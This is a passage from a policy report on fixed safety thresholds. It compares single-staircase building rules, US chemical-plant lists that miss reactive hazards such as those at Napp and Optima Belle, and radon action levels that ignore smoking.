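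The Dutch evidence covers more buildings but is mixed. In the Netherlands, walk-up blocks of three to five storeys with one staircase are common, and from 2001 to 2008 their fire death rate was about the same as the average Dutch home's. But they had more injuries and more rescues. In later Dutch data that Rodnyansky presents, these blocks account for 11% of fatal house fires and 27% of rescues. Fire crews seem to be partly making up for the missing staircase, and the Dutch government was uneasy about relying on them. Its consultants calculated that self-closing flat doors alone could cut the risk of needing rescue by up to 76%.

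### What the second staircase costs

Contractors quoted Pew between $190,000 and $380,000 for one indoor staircase in a six-storey building in the south-eastern US. For a small block that costs $3 million to build, that is 6% to 13% of the construction cost. In a five-storey building on a 25-foot-wide plot in Jersey City, the extra staircase and its corridor took up about 7% of the floor area. Both examples are small buildings, whereas a staircase is a minor expense in a block of 200 flats.

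We can compare this cost with the number of lives a second staircase might save. Suppose the six-storey block has 24 flats and, at the city's average household size, about 58 residents. If a second staircase prevented every fire death there for 50 years, at the rate for other New York homes, it would save about 0.013 lives, at a cost of roughly $14 million to $29 million per life. US federal agencies generally value a prevented death at somewhat over $10 million, so the staircase would look like poor value even on this very generous assumption. But if having only one staircase tripled the risk, which the New York data can't rule out, a second could save twice as many lives as this estimate and might be worth building. The calculation leaves out injuries, damage and the rent lost on the floor space.

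### The fire services' objections

Fire services have mostly opposed taller buildings with one staircase. The main arguments appear in IAFF's *Single-Stair Buildings Increase Risk* (2026), a set of talking points from the firefighters' union for the US and Canada. The union calls the lone staircase a single point of failure and doubts that sprinklers, alarms and doors will work when needed. It cites the Minnesota finding that sprinklers' failure to release water accounts for about 97% of the modelled risk.

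Sprinklers released water in 88% of the fires that should have set them off. Baldassarra and colleagues concluded that if better maintenance raised this to 96%, or if the shared corridors had smoke detectors, their smaller eight-level design with one staircase would be no riskier than the four-level kind Minnesota already allowed. The union argues that fire protection decays because residents prop doors open and leave things in corridors, and poorer tenants have little power to demand repairs. Probably the best argument for a second staircase is that it needs much less upkeep than a sprinkler system.

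The union also objects that firefighters have to go up the stairs while residents are coming down. It cites modelling by California's state fire agency, in which evacuating a small block took 2 minutes 23 seconds with the stairs clear and 6 minutes 35 seconds with firefighters on them. Baldassarra and colleagues found that this two-way traffic was not a significant factor, partly because so few people live in such buildings. Both results could be right, since four extra minutes are dangerous only if smoke reaches the stairs in that time.

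However, firefighters can let smoke into the stairs themselves, because a hose running from the stairs to a burning flat holds both the stair door and the flat door open. The Minnesota analysis generally assumes that no fire crew intervenes, and its event tree treats the two open doors as separate failures. A crew may open both together in the same fires that sprinklers have failed to control, so the model could understate the value of a second staircase.

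Pew replies that two staircases don't reliably keep residents and firefighters apart. In a Manhattan high-rise without sprinklers, a crew propped open a door on the staircase they had chosen for their hose. Smoke killed a man who was probably already on his way down that staircase, and the building had no public address system to direct people to the other one. The long corridors that connect two staircases are also a hazard. When Dutch researchers burned a sofa in a flat without sprinklers and opened the flat's door, the corridor outside filled with smoke within seconds.

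The union's most troubling recent example is a fire in Manhattan on 4 May 2026, which killed three people and injured 14. According to the union, smoke filled the staircase that was the building's only exit. Sequeira doesn't give the building's age or mention sprinklers, and a fire in an old building without sprinklers would be weak evidence about the new laws. But three deaths equal the New York total in the Pew study, so one such fire in a modern building would have doubled it.

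Existing research does not settle the dispute. In *Fire Safety in single-exit stair residential buildings*, Gachuche, Ali and Beshir (2026) reviewed 194 studies for Canada's National Research Council and found that only 9% dealt with single exits. They judged it impossible to conclude whether one exit is as safe as two.

### Laws that allow more storeys under set conditions

Lawmakers have gone ahead anyway, mostly by allowing buildings above three storeys to have a single staircase if they meet certain conditions. The model code has raised its limit by one storey. Reformers first asked for six storeys and then accepted four. International Code Council's *Middle housing updates* reports that the officials who vote on the code backed this compromise by 86 to 34 in April 2026. The version that the code committee had approved allowed at most four flats and 4,000 square feet on each floor. The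 2027 code has legal force only where a state or city adopts it.

The table lists the main laws that allowed more than three storeys in late 2026. "Sprinklers" there means sprinklers throughout the building.

| Place | Most storeys with one staircase | Main conditions or scope |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 6 | Usually 2,000 sq ft a floor; non-combustible structure; sprinklers; smoke vent above the stairs |
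| Seattle, and Honolulu with small changes | 6 | Four flats a floor; 20 ft from flat door to stairs; sprinklers; outdoor or pressurised stairs |
| Montana | 6 | Applies statewide; limits on floor area |
| Texas, Tennessee | 6 | Only where local government opts in |
| Idaho | 6, or 5 if people can use the roof | Only where local government opts in; sprinklers; smoke detection; limit on flats per floor |
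| Colorado | 5 | Cities above 100,000 people must allow it by 1 December 2027 |
| Georgia, Vermont | 4 | Four flats a floor; 35 ft from flat door to stairs; sprinklers |
| Minnesota (2026 state code) | 4 | Four flats and 4,000 sq ft a floor; 35 ft from flat door to stairs; sprinklers |
| New Hampshire, Puerto Rico | 4 | Own state or territorial rules |

Some cities have set their own height limits for single-stair buildings, including Culver City, California, at six storeys and Portland, Oregon, at four (CalMatters, 2026). The Maryland Department of Labor's *Building Code Requirements for Single–Staircase Buildings Study* (2026), published on 1 December, counts more than three dozen states, provinces and cities that have changed their rules or studied the question since 2023. The department asked for clear authority to set standards for buildings of up to six storeys. California's State Fire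 Marshal recommended only four, with extra safety rules, and warned against six without another study (Christopher, 2026, *California's fire safety regulators are finally out with a 'single stair' report*). Connecticut repealed its 2024 law this year after fire officials objected.

An inspector can check most of these conditions from the plans, but can't tell whether the sprinklers will still work in twenty years. The Washington State Building Code Council (2026) tried to address this in its text for buildings with up to five storeys of flats served by one exit. The text authorises fire officials to inspect these buildings at least once a year.

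How much a second staircase matters also depends on the strength of the local fire service, which few of the laws take into account. Members of Minnesota's advisory group said that a remote department might send three or four people, arriving up to 30 minutes after the call. Colorado's bill, as introduced, covered only large cities whose fire service had been accredited by a specified body.

Nobody knows which conditions contribute most to safety. New York relies on concrete and steel, while Seattle allows timber but requires stronger sprinklers and either a fan system or outdoor stairs to keep smoke away. The Pew researchers could not say whether modern safety features or the buildings' small size explained the low number of deaths. A state that adopts only some of one city's conditions may therefore leave out those that matter most for safety.

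### England's new limit

England has moved in the opposite direction. Until July 2023 it had no height limit for blocks with one staircase, such as Grenfell Tower. The government first proposed a limit of 30 metres, then chose 18, the height it also uses for higher-risk buildings. The requirement for a second staircase in new blocks above 18 metres took effect on 30 September 2026. Ministers argued that a second staircase provides a backup in an extreme fire and reduces conflict between residents going down and firefighters coming up.

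American firefighters make much the same arguments, but in England they apply to taller buildings. English flats above 11 metres need sprinklers anyway, so a developer can't install them to avoid the second staircase. A small floor doesn't exempt a building either, so a narrow ten-storey block with two flats on each floor now needs two staircases. Pew found a median limit of 28 metres among the 34 national codes it compared, so England has gone from having no limit to being stricter than most of them.

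## Chemical plants: lists of substances and the conditions they leave out

The danger from a single drum in a chemical plant can change within minutes, depending on how hot it gets, what leaks into it and which vessel workers empty it into, whereas a building's height and staircases stay the same for decades. Two American rules for chemical plants nevertheless depend mainly on which substances a plant holds and how much of each.

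Two US chemical safety rules followed the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant and quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard, which protects workers. In 1996, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Risk Management Program rule, which also protects people living nearby.

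The OSHA standard applies to a process with a listed chemical at or above a set quantity, or with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas in one place. The company must then run a 14-part safety programme, which includes collecting data on its chemicals' stability and analysing what could go wrong. The EPA's rule has its own list and quantities, and requires similar precautions plus an estimate of the worst possible release and an emergency plan. Companies outside both rules still have a general legal duty to deal with hazards. But to penalise a company under its version of that duty, OSHA must show that the company or its industry recognised the hazard, and in 2002 it had no agreed industry standard on reactive chemicals to help show this.

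The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't make rules, reviewed the rules in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). It found that only 38 of the 137 entries on OSHA's list were there because the chemical was highly reactive. These were the chemicals rated 3 or 4 on a 1975 list by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body that rates how unstable a substance is by itself on a scale from 0 to 4. The EPA listed chemicals for being toxic or flammable but none for being reactive, because it could find no property of a single substance that would identify the dangerously reactive ones.

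The NFPA designed its ratings for emergency crews, who need to know how a stored substance might behave in a fire. The ratings cover only 325 chemicals and, apart from reactions with water, do not consider contact with other substances. The NFPA told the Board that they were not a sufficient basis for a regulatory list.

### How a reaction runs away

Many industrial reactions give off heat, which a cooling system carries away. A runaway starts when the reaction produces heat faster than the heat can escape. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise, but the heat lost through the vessel wall rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

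Suppose a mixture at 80°C, with coolant at 20°C, produces and loses 100 units of heat a minute. At 90°C it would produce 200 and lose about 117. At 100°C it would produce 400 and lose about 133. The heat may then start an unintended second reaction, often one that breaks the chemicals down into gas. If the gas can't escape fast enough, the vessel bursts.

Chemicals that are not on OSHA's list can also cause fatal explosions. In April 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, were blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite, both of which react with water. Water got into the blender, probably because of a mechanical failure. The workers noticed heat and a foul smell and started emptying the blender, but the contents ignited and the explosion killed five of them. The NFPA rated the two ingredients 1 and 2, so neither was on OSHA's list. The company that ordered the blend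 had rated it 3 on its own safety data sheet, but the NFPA had not rated the blend.

Mixing two chemicals by mistake can be just as deadly. In June 1999 a tanker driver brought sodium hydrosulfide solution to the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan during the night shift. The shift supervisor had only ever received ferrous sulfate at night, so he assumed this was more of it and sent the driver to the ferrous sulfate tank. The two chemicals reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that killed the driver. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list or had an NFPA rating.

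Sometimes heat from outside is enough to cause an accident. At a warehouse in West Helena, Arkansas, in 1997, bulk sacks of an unrated pesticide stood too close to a hot pipe. The pesticide probably broke down and gave off flammable vapour, and the explosion killed three firefighters.

### What the Board found in 167 accidents

The Board began its investigation after a runaway reaction injured nine people at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, in 1998. Its staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports, for uncontrolled reactions with serious consequences. They left out transport, mining, laboratories, explosives factories and ordinary fires. They found 167 incidents between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. Nearly 50 incidents injured people outside the plant or forced them to evacuate or stay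 indoors.

More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither the OSHA standard nor the EPA rule covered. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board classed the chemicals as covered by the OSHA standard in 30% of incidents and not covered in 50%, and couldn't tell in the other 20%. For the EPA rule, the figures were 20%, 60% and 20%.

These figures measure how well the lists match the chemicals involved in accidents, not how many regulated and unregulated plants had accidents. The Board checked whether the chemical was covered, but usually didn't know how much of it the plant had. Some plants with a listed chemical may have held too little for the rule to apply, and some with an unlisted one may have been covered because of something else in the same process. Many of the accidents also happened before the rules existed.

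After the Napp explosion, six labour unions asked OSHA to add chemicals with lower ratings to its list. The Board's breakdown by rating shows how much that would have helped.

| Lowest NFPA rating on the list | Share of the 167 incidents with a chemical that qualifies |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3% |
| 3 (OSHA's choice) | 11% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 1 (the unions' request) | 42% |
| 0 | 63% |

Even a list of every chemical the NFPA had rated would have left out the chemicals in more than a third of the incidents. Rating more substances would cover some of these. But about a fifth of the incidents involved chemicals rated 0, which by themselves normally stay stable even in a fire. A more accurate rating would not help there, because the danger came from what people did with the chemical or what they mixed it with, and the rule leaves out this moderator.

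The Board concluded that lists are inadequate for regulating reactive hazards, and that rules should account for combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process. It asked OSHA to extend its standard on that basis, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction releases, a plant's accident history or its industry. It asked the EPA to cover reactive hazards that could seriously harm the public.

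Published literature already described the dangerous reaction in over 90% of the incidents, so companies could in principle have found out about most of these hazards. However, it is easier to look up a reaction after an accident than to pick it out beforehand. A plant with 100 chemicals has 4,950 possible pairs, before anyone considers temperature or concentration. Computer programs can screen for dangerous pairs, but five of the nine companies that answered the Board's survey considered such tools "not valuable". The cause was at least partly known for only 37 incidents, and in more than 60% of those, the company had failed to identify the hazard or evaluate it properly.

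### The dryer at Optima Belle

A fatal explosion in December 2020 showed that the gap remained. Optima Belle, a contract chemical processor in Belle, West Virginia, was removing water from a chlorine-based bleach powder for the Clearon Corporation in a rotating dryer that could be sealed and pressurized. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, neither company had used this type of dryer for the substance before. Clearon had not told Optima Belle enough about the powder's properties, and neither company had assessed how the powder would behave when heated.

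The powder began to break down at a lower temperature than expected. The gas it released raised the pressure beyond what the dryer could withstand, and at about 10 pm on 8 December the dryer exploded and released toxic chlorine. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Investigation Report* describes how fragments hit a methanol pipe, which caught fire. The explosion happened during the first trial batch, according to the Board's *Investigative Update* (2021).

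The explosion killed one worker, and a projectile that landed on a nearby highway injured a local resident. Debris flew almost half a mile, and the authorities told everyone within two miles to stay indoors for more than four hours. The damage came to about $33.1 million. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) lists the lack of coverage under both federal rules as one of the safety issues.

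The OSHA standard would have required data on the powder's thermal stability and an analysis of the drying process, and nobody had done this work. Adding the powder to the list would have brought the dryer under the standard, but also any warehouse that stored the same weight of powder in sealed drums without heating it.

But coverage doesn't guarantee that a company does the required safety work well. In 1999 a hydroxylamine explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania killed five people. Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list. The company was making a 50% solution, but the liquid in one tank had reached 86%, a concentration at which hydroxylamine can explode. The Board found that the company had not adequately evaluated this danger. Optima Belle might have made a similar mistake even if the standard had covered it.

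### What accident records leave out

The 167 accidents can reveal hazards that OSHA's standard missed, but not false alarms, because they don't include plants that follow the standard at great expense and would never have had a serious accident anyway. They also leave out uncovered plants that ran safely for twenty years, so nobody can calculate from these records how often an uncovered plant has an accident.

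The NFPA ratings could still have been a good way to choose which chemicals to list first, even though chemicals rated 3 or 4 were involved in only about 10% of the incidents. If, for example, only 1% of all processes used such chemicals, those processes would be about eleven times as likely as others to have a serious accident, and OSHA would have been right to start with them.

The missing number matters even more for deciding whether to extend the rules. The 167 incidents killed about five people a year. Suppose half of those deaths happened in processes that neither rule covered, and that wider coverage would have prevented them all. At roughly $10 million per death prevented, the benefit would be $25 million a year. If the change brought in 1,000 processes, it would be worth spending up to $25,000 a year on each. If it brought in 50,000, the figure would be only $500. (This leaves out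 injuries and property damage, which would raise both figures. At least a dozen of the accidents destroyed more than $10 million of property.)

In 1996 two trade associations told OSHA that the unions' proposals would greatly increase costs, many of them for small businesses, without substantial benefits. They may have been right, but neither they nor the Board knew how many processes were involved.

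The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003) says its count of 167 incidents is almost certainly too low, mainly because less severe accidents are hard to find, and warns against using the figures for accident rates or trends. In its 2002 investigation, the Board also accepted that a wider rule would cover some processes that could not cause a catastrophe, because in some plants the vessel, blast walls or emergency vents would contain even a runaway reaction. It suggested exempting companies that could prove their plants were safe in this way, which would also reward them for building safer plants.

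### New Jersey's conditional threshold

In August 2003, New Jersey added reactive chemicals to the state programme that enforces its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, without waiting for the federal agencies to act. Runaway reactions had caused two serious explosions in the state in eight years, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* (2003).

Some of these are individual substances, each with its own fixed quantity. For mixtures, the state uses a conditional threshold, which the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Guidance for Determining the Applicability of the TCPA Program Rules* (2009) explains. A company first checks whether it intentionally mixes substances in a process vessel and whether any of them contains a chemical group on the state's list. If so, it calculates how much the mixture would weigh if it filled the vessel. If the weight is below 2,400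 pounds, the mixture is exempt. Otherwise, the company works out how much heat the reaction gives off per gram. If the heat is below 100 calories per gram, the mixture is also exempt. If it is higher, the company looks up the threshold quantity for that amount of heat.

The Department gives the example of a 2,000-gallon reactor that makes two products at different times of year. A full load of the first weighs 16,920 pounds but releases only 78 calories per gram, not counting the solvent, so it is exempt. A full load of the second weighs 11,500 pounds and releases 210 calories per gram. The threshold for 200 to 300 calories per gram is 8,700 pounds, so the state's rules apply. A rule based on weight alone would have wrongly treated the first product as the greater hazard.

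This is close to the simple model from the start of the report, with the weight as x and the heat per gram as m. Multiplying them gives the total heat the vessel could release. The state's original proposal followed the same logic, setting each threshold at the weight whose explosion would produce a pressure wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch 100 metres away.

The state also made the rule hard to evade. A company can't avoid it by promising to fill the vessel only halfway. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act Program* (2003) explains, in its response to comments on the rule, that the department's review of accident reports had shown such procedures often failing in unusual circumstances. The company also has to count the heat from any further reactions up to 400°C. It may stop at a lower temperature only if it shows that the vessel could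 not get hotter, even after a cooling failure, contamination or a fire outside. Companies do the test or calculation themselves but must keep the records for inspectors. One common test needs only a few milligrams of the mixture, so measuring the heat is fairly inexpensive.

The rule still leaves out some of the accidents that the Board studied, because a threshold that takes account of one condition can miss hazards that depend on another. It covers only substances that a company mixes on purpose, so it would not have applied to the delivery at Whitehall Leather. It also counts only reactions that give off heat. In 2001 three workers died at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia while opening a tank in which waste plastic had been breaking down and producing gas. That reaction absorbed heat, so the rule would not have counted it.

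Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether New Jersey's rule reduced accidents. The number of facilities in the whole state programme fell from 600 in 1988 to 104 in 2003, but that was before the rule on reactive chemicals took effect. These accidents are also so rare that it would be hard to detect an effect. If New Jersey had one-twentieth of the Board's national total, it would have about eight accidents in twenty years on average. Even if the rule had done nothing, there would be about a one in ten chance of four or fewer. The best evidence in the rule's favour is that a small agency, with 11 staff positions in the programme in 2003, could take it on, and that the state was still updating its guidance in 2022.

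### Why the federal rules still rely on lists

OSHA had considered acting before the Board asked it to. After the Napp explosion, a joint investigation by OSHA and the EPA recommended in 1997 that both agencies consider adding reactive chemicals to their lists. In May 2001 OSHA announced that it would consider the change, but it dropped the plan later that year, which the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection attributes to a lack of resources. The head of OSHA told the Board in May 2002 that the agency might return to the subject.

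That explains why OSHA abandoned its own plan, which it did before the Board made its recommendation. OSHA does not seem to have published a fuller explanation of why it has not adopted the recommendation since. The trade associations' opposition and the difficulty of the task probably contributed. A rule based on each company's own hazard analysis would require inspectors with enough expertise to judge that analysis.

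The technical reason the EPA gave the Board was that it had not found a sound method for deciding which substances were reactive. New Jersey's rule weakens that argument because it offers a usable, if incomplete, measure. The EPA's legal reason was that it reads the law as requiring a list of individual substances, so Congress might have to change it. OSHA has less of an excuse on the legal point because its standard already covers flammable liquids and gases as a class.

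After Optima Belle, the Board sent OSHA almost the same recommendation again in July 2023. The AIHA (2023), an association for workplace health specialists, reported that the Board urged both agencies to "close a glaring gap in their chemical regulations".

In 2026 the EPA proposed to loosen its programme, mostly by removing duties it had added in 2024 rather than by changing which plants are covered. Existing refineries and chemical plants would no longer have to assess whether safer technology was practicable. Companies would no longer have to give certain employees the authority to stop dangerous work, and the EPA would delete the text requiring companies to consider power cuts and natural hazards. The EPA argued that some requirements duplicated others and that no specific data showed that the rules reduced accidents.

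The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) replied on 5 May that this would be "a significant step backwards". It pointed out that many of the duties had not yet taken full effect, so removing them would make it impossible to measure whether they worked. That is a fair answer to the EPA's point about data, but it isn't evidence that the duties work.

Under the 2024 rule, a plant that has one reportable accidental release must have its next safety audit done by an outside auditor. The EPA proposed either dropping this requirement or raising the threshold to two releases in five years. Under the second option, the requirement would also expire after ten years, whatever the audits had shown.

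The Board tested these options on Honeywell's plant in Geismar, Louisiana. A toxic release killed a worker there in October 2021, an explosion caused another release in January 2023, and a third release seriously injured a worker in June 2024. The 2024 rule would have required an outside audit in 2023, which would probably have been finished before the third accident. With a threshold of two releases, the audit would not have been due until 2026. The Board could say only that an earlier audit might have prevented the third accident, because nobody knows whether an outside auditor would have found the fault.

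The Board also repeated its 2002 request that the EPA cover reactive hazards. The EPA had said in 2022 it intended to review its list with these hazards in mind, and the Board asked what progress it had made.

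## Radon in homes: one action level for smokers and non-smokers

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms when uranium in soil and rock decays. It seeps into houses through cracks in the foundations and builds up, especially in basements. People exhale most of the gas they breathe in, but radon decays into other radioactive elements that settle in the lungs and can cause cancer. A test lasting two days to a week gives a first reading of the level in a home. The test avoids the main problem with OSHA's chemical list because it measures the hazard itself where people breathe it.

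Americans measure radon in picocuries per litre (pCi/L), which shows how fast radon atoms are decaying in a litre of air. The average is about 1.3 in American homes and 0.4 outdoors. The EPA's action level is 4 pCi/L. It advises people to fix their home at or above that level and to consider fixing it between 2 and 4. The CDC fact sheet *Radon by the Numbers* says 1 in 15 American homes has a high level.

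For most homeowners the action level is only advice. The EPA regulates radon very little, which leaves the rules to states and towns, according to *Lung Cancer Incidence in Counties at Low and High Risk of Radon*. Iowa requires every school to test by July 2027 (KSCJ, *Requiring radon mitigation systems in new home, duplex construction in Iowa*, 2026). Illinois only recommends testing in schools, but a bill described in NCTV17's *Naperville couple pushing for mandated radon testing in Illinois schools* would require it by 2029 and make any school with a high result hire a professional to lower the level.

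Canada also relies mainly on guidelines. The Canadian Press' *Radon in Newfoundland public housing a reminder of urgent national problem* reports that 23 of 172 public housing units tested in Newfoundland and Labrador exceeded the federal guideline, and that tenants have little control over whether anyone fixes their homes. Britain already required builders to include basic protection in new homes in areas where enough existing homes exceeded the action level of 200 becquerels per cubic metre (5.4 pCi/L) when Gray, Read and colleagues (2009) studied it in *Lung cancer deaths from indoor radon and the cost effectiveness and potential*.

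None of these rules depends on whether the people in the building smoke.

### How smoking changes the risk

EPA (2003) estimated that lifelong exposure to radon at 4 pCi/L would at least partly cause fatal lung cancer in about 62 in 1,000 current smokers and 7.3 in 1,000 people who have never smoked, a ratio of about 8.5. For everyone who has ever smoked, including those who quit, the estimate is 41 in 1,000. The agency thought its estimates for the whole population and for people who have ever smoked could be wrong by a factor of two or three. EPA's *Health Risk of Radon* web page still used the same figures in June 2026.

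The estimates come from a model in BEIR VI, a 1999 report by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The committee studied 11 groups of underground miners and concluded that radon and smoking together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but less than the two effects multiplied. *Tobacco-Smoking and Its Interaction with Radon*, an appendix to the report, explains this with an invented example in which 10 in 100,000 miners get lung cancer each year if they have neither smoked nor breathed much radon, 30 if they have only breathed radon, and 100 if they have only smoked.

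If the effects of radon and smoking added up, radon would cause 20 extra cases among smokers, as it does among non-smokers, for a total of 120. If they multiplied, radon would triple the smokers' rate from 100 to 300, as it triples the rate for non-smokers. The actual rate in the example is 200, between the two. Radon therefore causes 100 extra cases among smokers and only 20 among non-smokers, although it raises the smokers' rate by a smaller percentage.

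Data on miners show a similar pattern. Each unit of radon exposure raised the lung cancer rate by about 1.03% among people who had never smoked and 0.34% among smokers. But smokers start from a much higher rate, so the smaller percentage increase still means more deaths. The estimate for people who had never smoked is based on only 64 cancers, with a 95% range of 0.2% to 5.7%.

How much smoking changes the danger from radon depends on how their effects combine. If the effects simply added up, a given level of radon would be equally dangerous to everyone, and there would be no reason to treat smokers differently. Tomasek (2013), in *Lung Cancer Risk from Occupational and Environmental Radon and Role of Smoking*, found a pattern fairly close to this among Czech miners and residents. Gray and colleagues, however, estimate that moving from an average British home to one at the action level adds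 about 0.11 percentage points to a non-smoker's risk of dying of lung cancer by 75 and about 4 points to a smoker's, a ratio of roughly 36. The EPA's ratio of 8.5 falls between these two results.

### Equal risk and equal benefit

Based on the EPA's figures, and assuming risk is proportional to exposure, someone who has never smoked would face the same risk at about 34 pCi/L (4 × 62/7.3) as a smoker does at 4 pCi/L. A smoker's risk at about 0.5 pCi/L (4 × 7.3/62) would equal that of someone who has never smoked at 4 pCi/L.

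No regulator could enforce a limit of 0.5 for smokers' homes, because it is barely above the outdoor level. Repairs usually bring a house down to about 2, and the EPA says going lower is difficult. A smoker whose house is at 2 still has a risk of about 32 in 1,000, more than four times that of a non-smoker in an unrepaired house at 4. In 1988 Congress set a long-term goal of making indoor air as free of radon as outdoor air, according to the clinical review *Radon and lung cancer*, but the average American home is still at about three times the outdoor level.

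However, the decision to repair a particular house should depend on how much risk the repair removes for its price, not on equalizing risk between smokers and non-smokers. In the simple model, a safeguard removes all the harm, but a radon repair removes only the radon above 2, so the thresholds for the two groups are much closer together.

Suppose 4 pCi/L is the right action level for the average American, whose lifetime risk at that level is 23 in 1,000. Reducing radon to 2 would halve that risk and save 11.5 lives per 1,000 people. The same reduction in risk would come from lowering radon to 2 in smokers' houses that start at about 2.7, or in never-smokers' houses that start at about 8.3. By this test, a smoker's house at 3 is a miss because it should be repaired but is below the action level, and a never-smoker's house at 6 is a false alarm because it is above the action level but the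 benefit of repair is too small. Builders could meet both thresholds, so a conditional threshold is technically feasible, even though one based on equal risk is not.

### Reducing smoking instead of radon

About 86% of Americans who die of radon-related lung cancer are current or former smokers. Lantz, Mendez and Philbert (2013) argue in *Radon, Smoking, and Lung Cancer* that radon policy should therefore concentrate on them, by encouraging smokers to test and repair their homes and above all by helping people quit or never start. They also ask the EPA to explore separate action levels, because they think the 4 pCi/L level is far from cost-effective for people who have never smoked.

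Lantz and colleagues checked the websites of all 50 states in January 2011. Only 18 states said in their own text that radon is more dangerous for smokers, and only three directly encouraged smokers to test their homes, although many others linked to a page or leaflet that did. General campaigns had also made limited progress. Between 1990 and 2009, many more homes got systems to reduce radon, but the number of homes above 4 pCi/L still rose from 6.4 million to 8.1 million.

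*Effects of Radon Mitigation vs Smoking Cessation in Reducing Radon-Related Risk* (Mendez, Warner and Courant, 1998) compared the two approaches for a 40-year-old who has smoked since age 20. It assumed this person would stay in the same house for another ten years and then move about as often as other Americans. The table shows the lifetime risk of radon-related lung cancer.

| Choice at age 40 | House at 4 pCi/L | House at 10 pCi/L |
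|---|---|---|
| Keeps smoking, leaves the house as it is | 1.69% | 3.00% |
| Keeps smoking, repairs the house | 1.35% | 1.83% |
| Quits, leaves the house as it is | 0.81% | 1.45% |
| Quits and repairs the house | 0.65% | 0.90% |

Quitting smoking reduces the risk from radon more than removing the radon does, even in a house at 10 pCi/L. These risk estimates are lower than the EPA's because they account for Americans moving 10 or 11 times in their lives, and most of their other homes have little radon. Mendez and colleagues assumed that the effects of radon and smoking multiply, which makes the estimated benefit of quitting larger than it would be under BEIR VI's model. They also assumed that a smoker's risk falls slowly after quitting, which makes the estimate smaller. The bigger limitation is that they compared successfully quitting with successfully removing the radon, when many people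 who try to quit fail and a contractor can install a radon system in any willing household.

Smoking rates have been falling, which reduces radon deaths even if no houses are tested. Mendez, Alshangeety and colleagues (2011) projected in *The impact of declining smoking on radon-related lung cancer* that the fall in smoking would cut radon deaths by 15 percentage points by 2025. Repairing houses could cut them by at most 12 points, even if every house above the action level had been repaired at once in 2010. They projected that the decline in smoking alone would halve radon deaths by the end of the century.

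Although 2025 has passed, nobody can check this projection by counting, because a lung cancer caused by radon looks the same as any other. The EPA's estimate of 21,000 radon deaths a year is based on figures from 1995, when many more Americans smoked, so the number is probably lower now.

If fewer people smoke, radon's share of all lung cancers could rise even as the number of deaths falls. The EPA attributes about one in eight lung cancer deaths to radon among people who have smoked, but one in four among people who haven't. *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, published in January 2026, gives shares of 6.3% in Germany, 9.6% in France and about 13% in Ireland. Health Canada estimates 16%. A country with a high share may have more radon or fewer smokers than its neighbours, so the share is a poor measure of how well its radon policy is working.

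### Deaths below the action level

Another problem with a radon threshold is that most radon-related deaths occur below it, because most people live in homes with low or moderate levels and even a small risk to each of them adds up to many deaths. Gray and colleagues estimated that radon contributes to about 1,100 deaths a year in the UK. Only 4% of these deaths occur in the 0.4% of homes above the action level. About 70% occur in homes below 50 becquerels per cubic metre, a quarter of the action level.

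The US has more radon, so its threshold can prevent more lung cancers. Even so, the National Academies appendix cites an estimate that bringing every home above 4 pCi/L below that level would prevent about 3% of American lung cancers, while removing all indoor radon would prevent about 10%.

Gray and colleagues then calculated what different policies cost per quality-adjusted life year gained (one extra year of life in full health). British health authorities generally consider a treatment good value below £20,000 and poor value above £30,000. Finding and repairing existing homes with high radon cost £36,800 per year gained, even in an area with a lot of radon. Much of this was the cost of searching, because officials had to send 333 invitations to get 100 homes tested. Five of those homes were above the action level, and only one was repaired. Across the country, the policy would prevent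 0.9 deaths a year.

A lower action level of 100 becquerels would reduce the average cost of repairs to £29,800 per year of healthy life gained. The cost would be less than £14,000 if everyone in the area smoked, and more than £173,000 if nobody there had ever smoked. The gap is partly due to the high ratio of smokers' to non-smokers' risks in the British data, and would be smaller with the EPA's figures. But it would have to be much smaller before repairs for people who had never smoked became good value in Britain.

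New homes are much cheaper to protect. A sealed membrane under the ground floor cost about £100 and roughly halved the radon. Fitting one in every new home in the UK would cost £11,400 per year of healthy life gained, and after ten years it would prevent 44 deaths a year. The membrane is cheap enough to install in every new home, so this policy doesn't require anyone to measure radon or ask about smoking.

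Iowa's legislature followed similar reasoning in May 2026, when it sent the governor a bill requiring a pipe to vent radon from under every new house and duplex. A senator who builds homes told KSCJ that the pipe costs $400 to $500 and makes it cheaper to add a fan later. More than 70% of Iowa homes have radon levels at which the EPA recommends action, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Bill adding radon mitigation to state building code passes out of House* (2026), so a rule that applied only after a high reading would exempt fairly few of them.

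British experience suggests that someone should still test finished houses. In areas with the most radon, builders also had to install pipework for a future fan, but nobody had to measure the radon or fit the fan. Gray and colleagues found that this extra requirement raised costs without further reducing radon.

### Why the EPA kept one level

Replying to the proposal for separate action levels, two EPA scientists objected in *Lung Cancer Efforts Need Stronger Emphasis on Reducing Radon Exposure* (Conrath and Pawel, 2013) that a risk of 7 in 1,000 is already very high for someone who has never smoked. The EPA usually aims to keep risks from pollutants between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. But even the risk from outdoor air exceeds that range, because a lifetime at 0.4 pCi/L carries a risk of about 7 in 10,000 for someone who has never smoked. The EPA therefore can't use its usual range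 to choose between action levels of 4 and 8 pCi/L.

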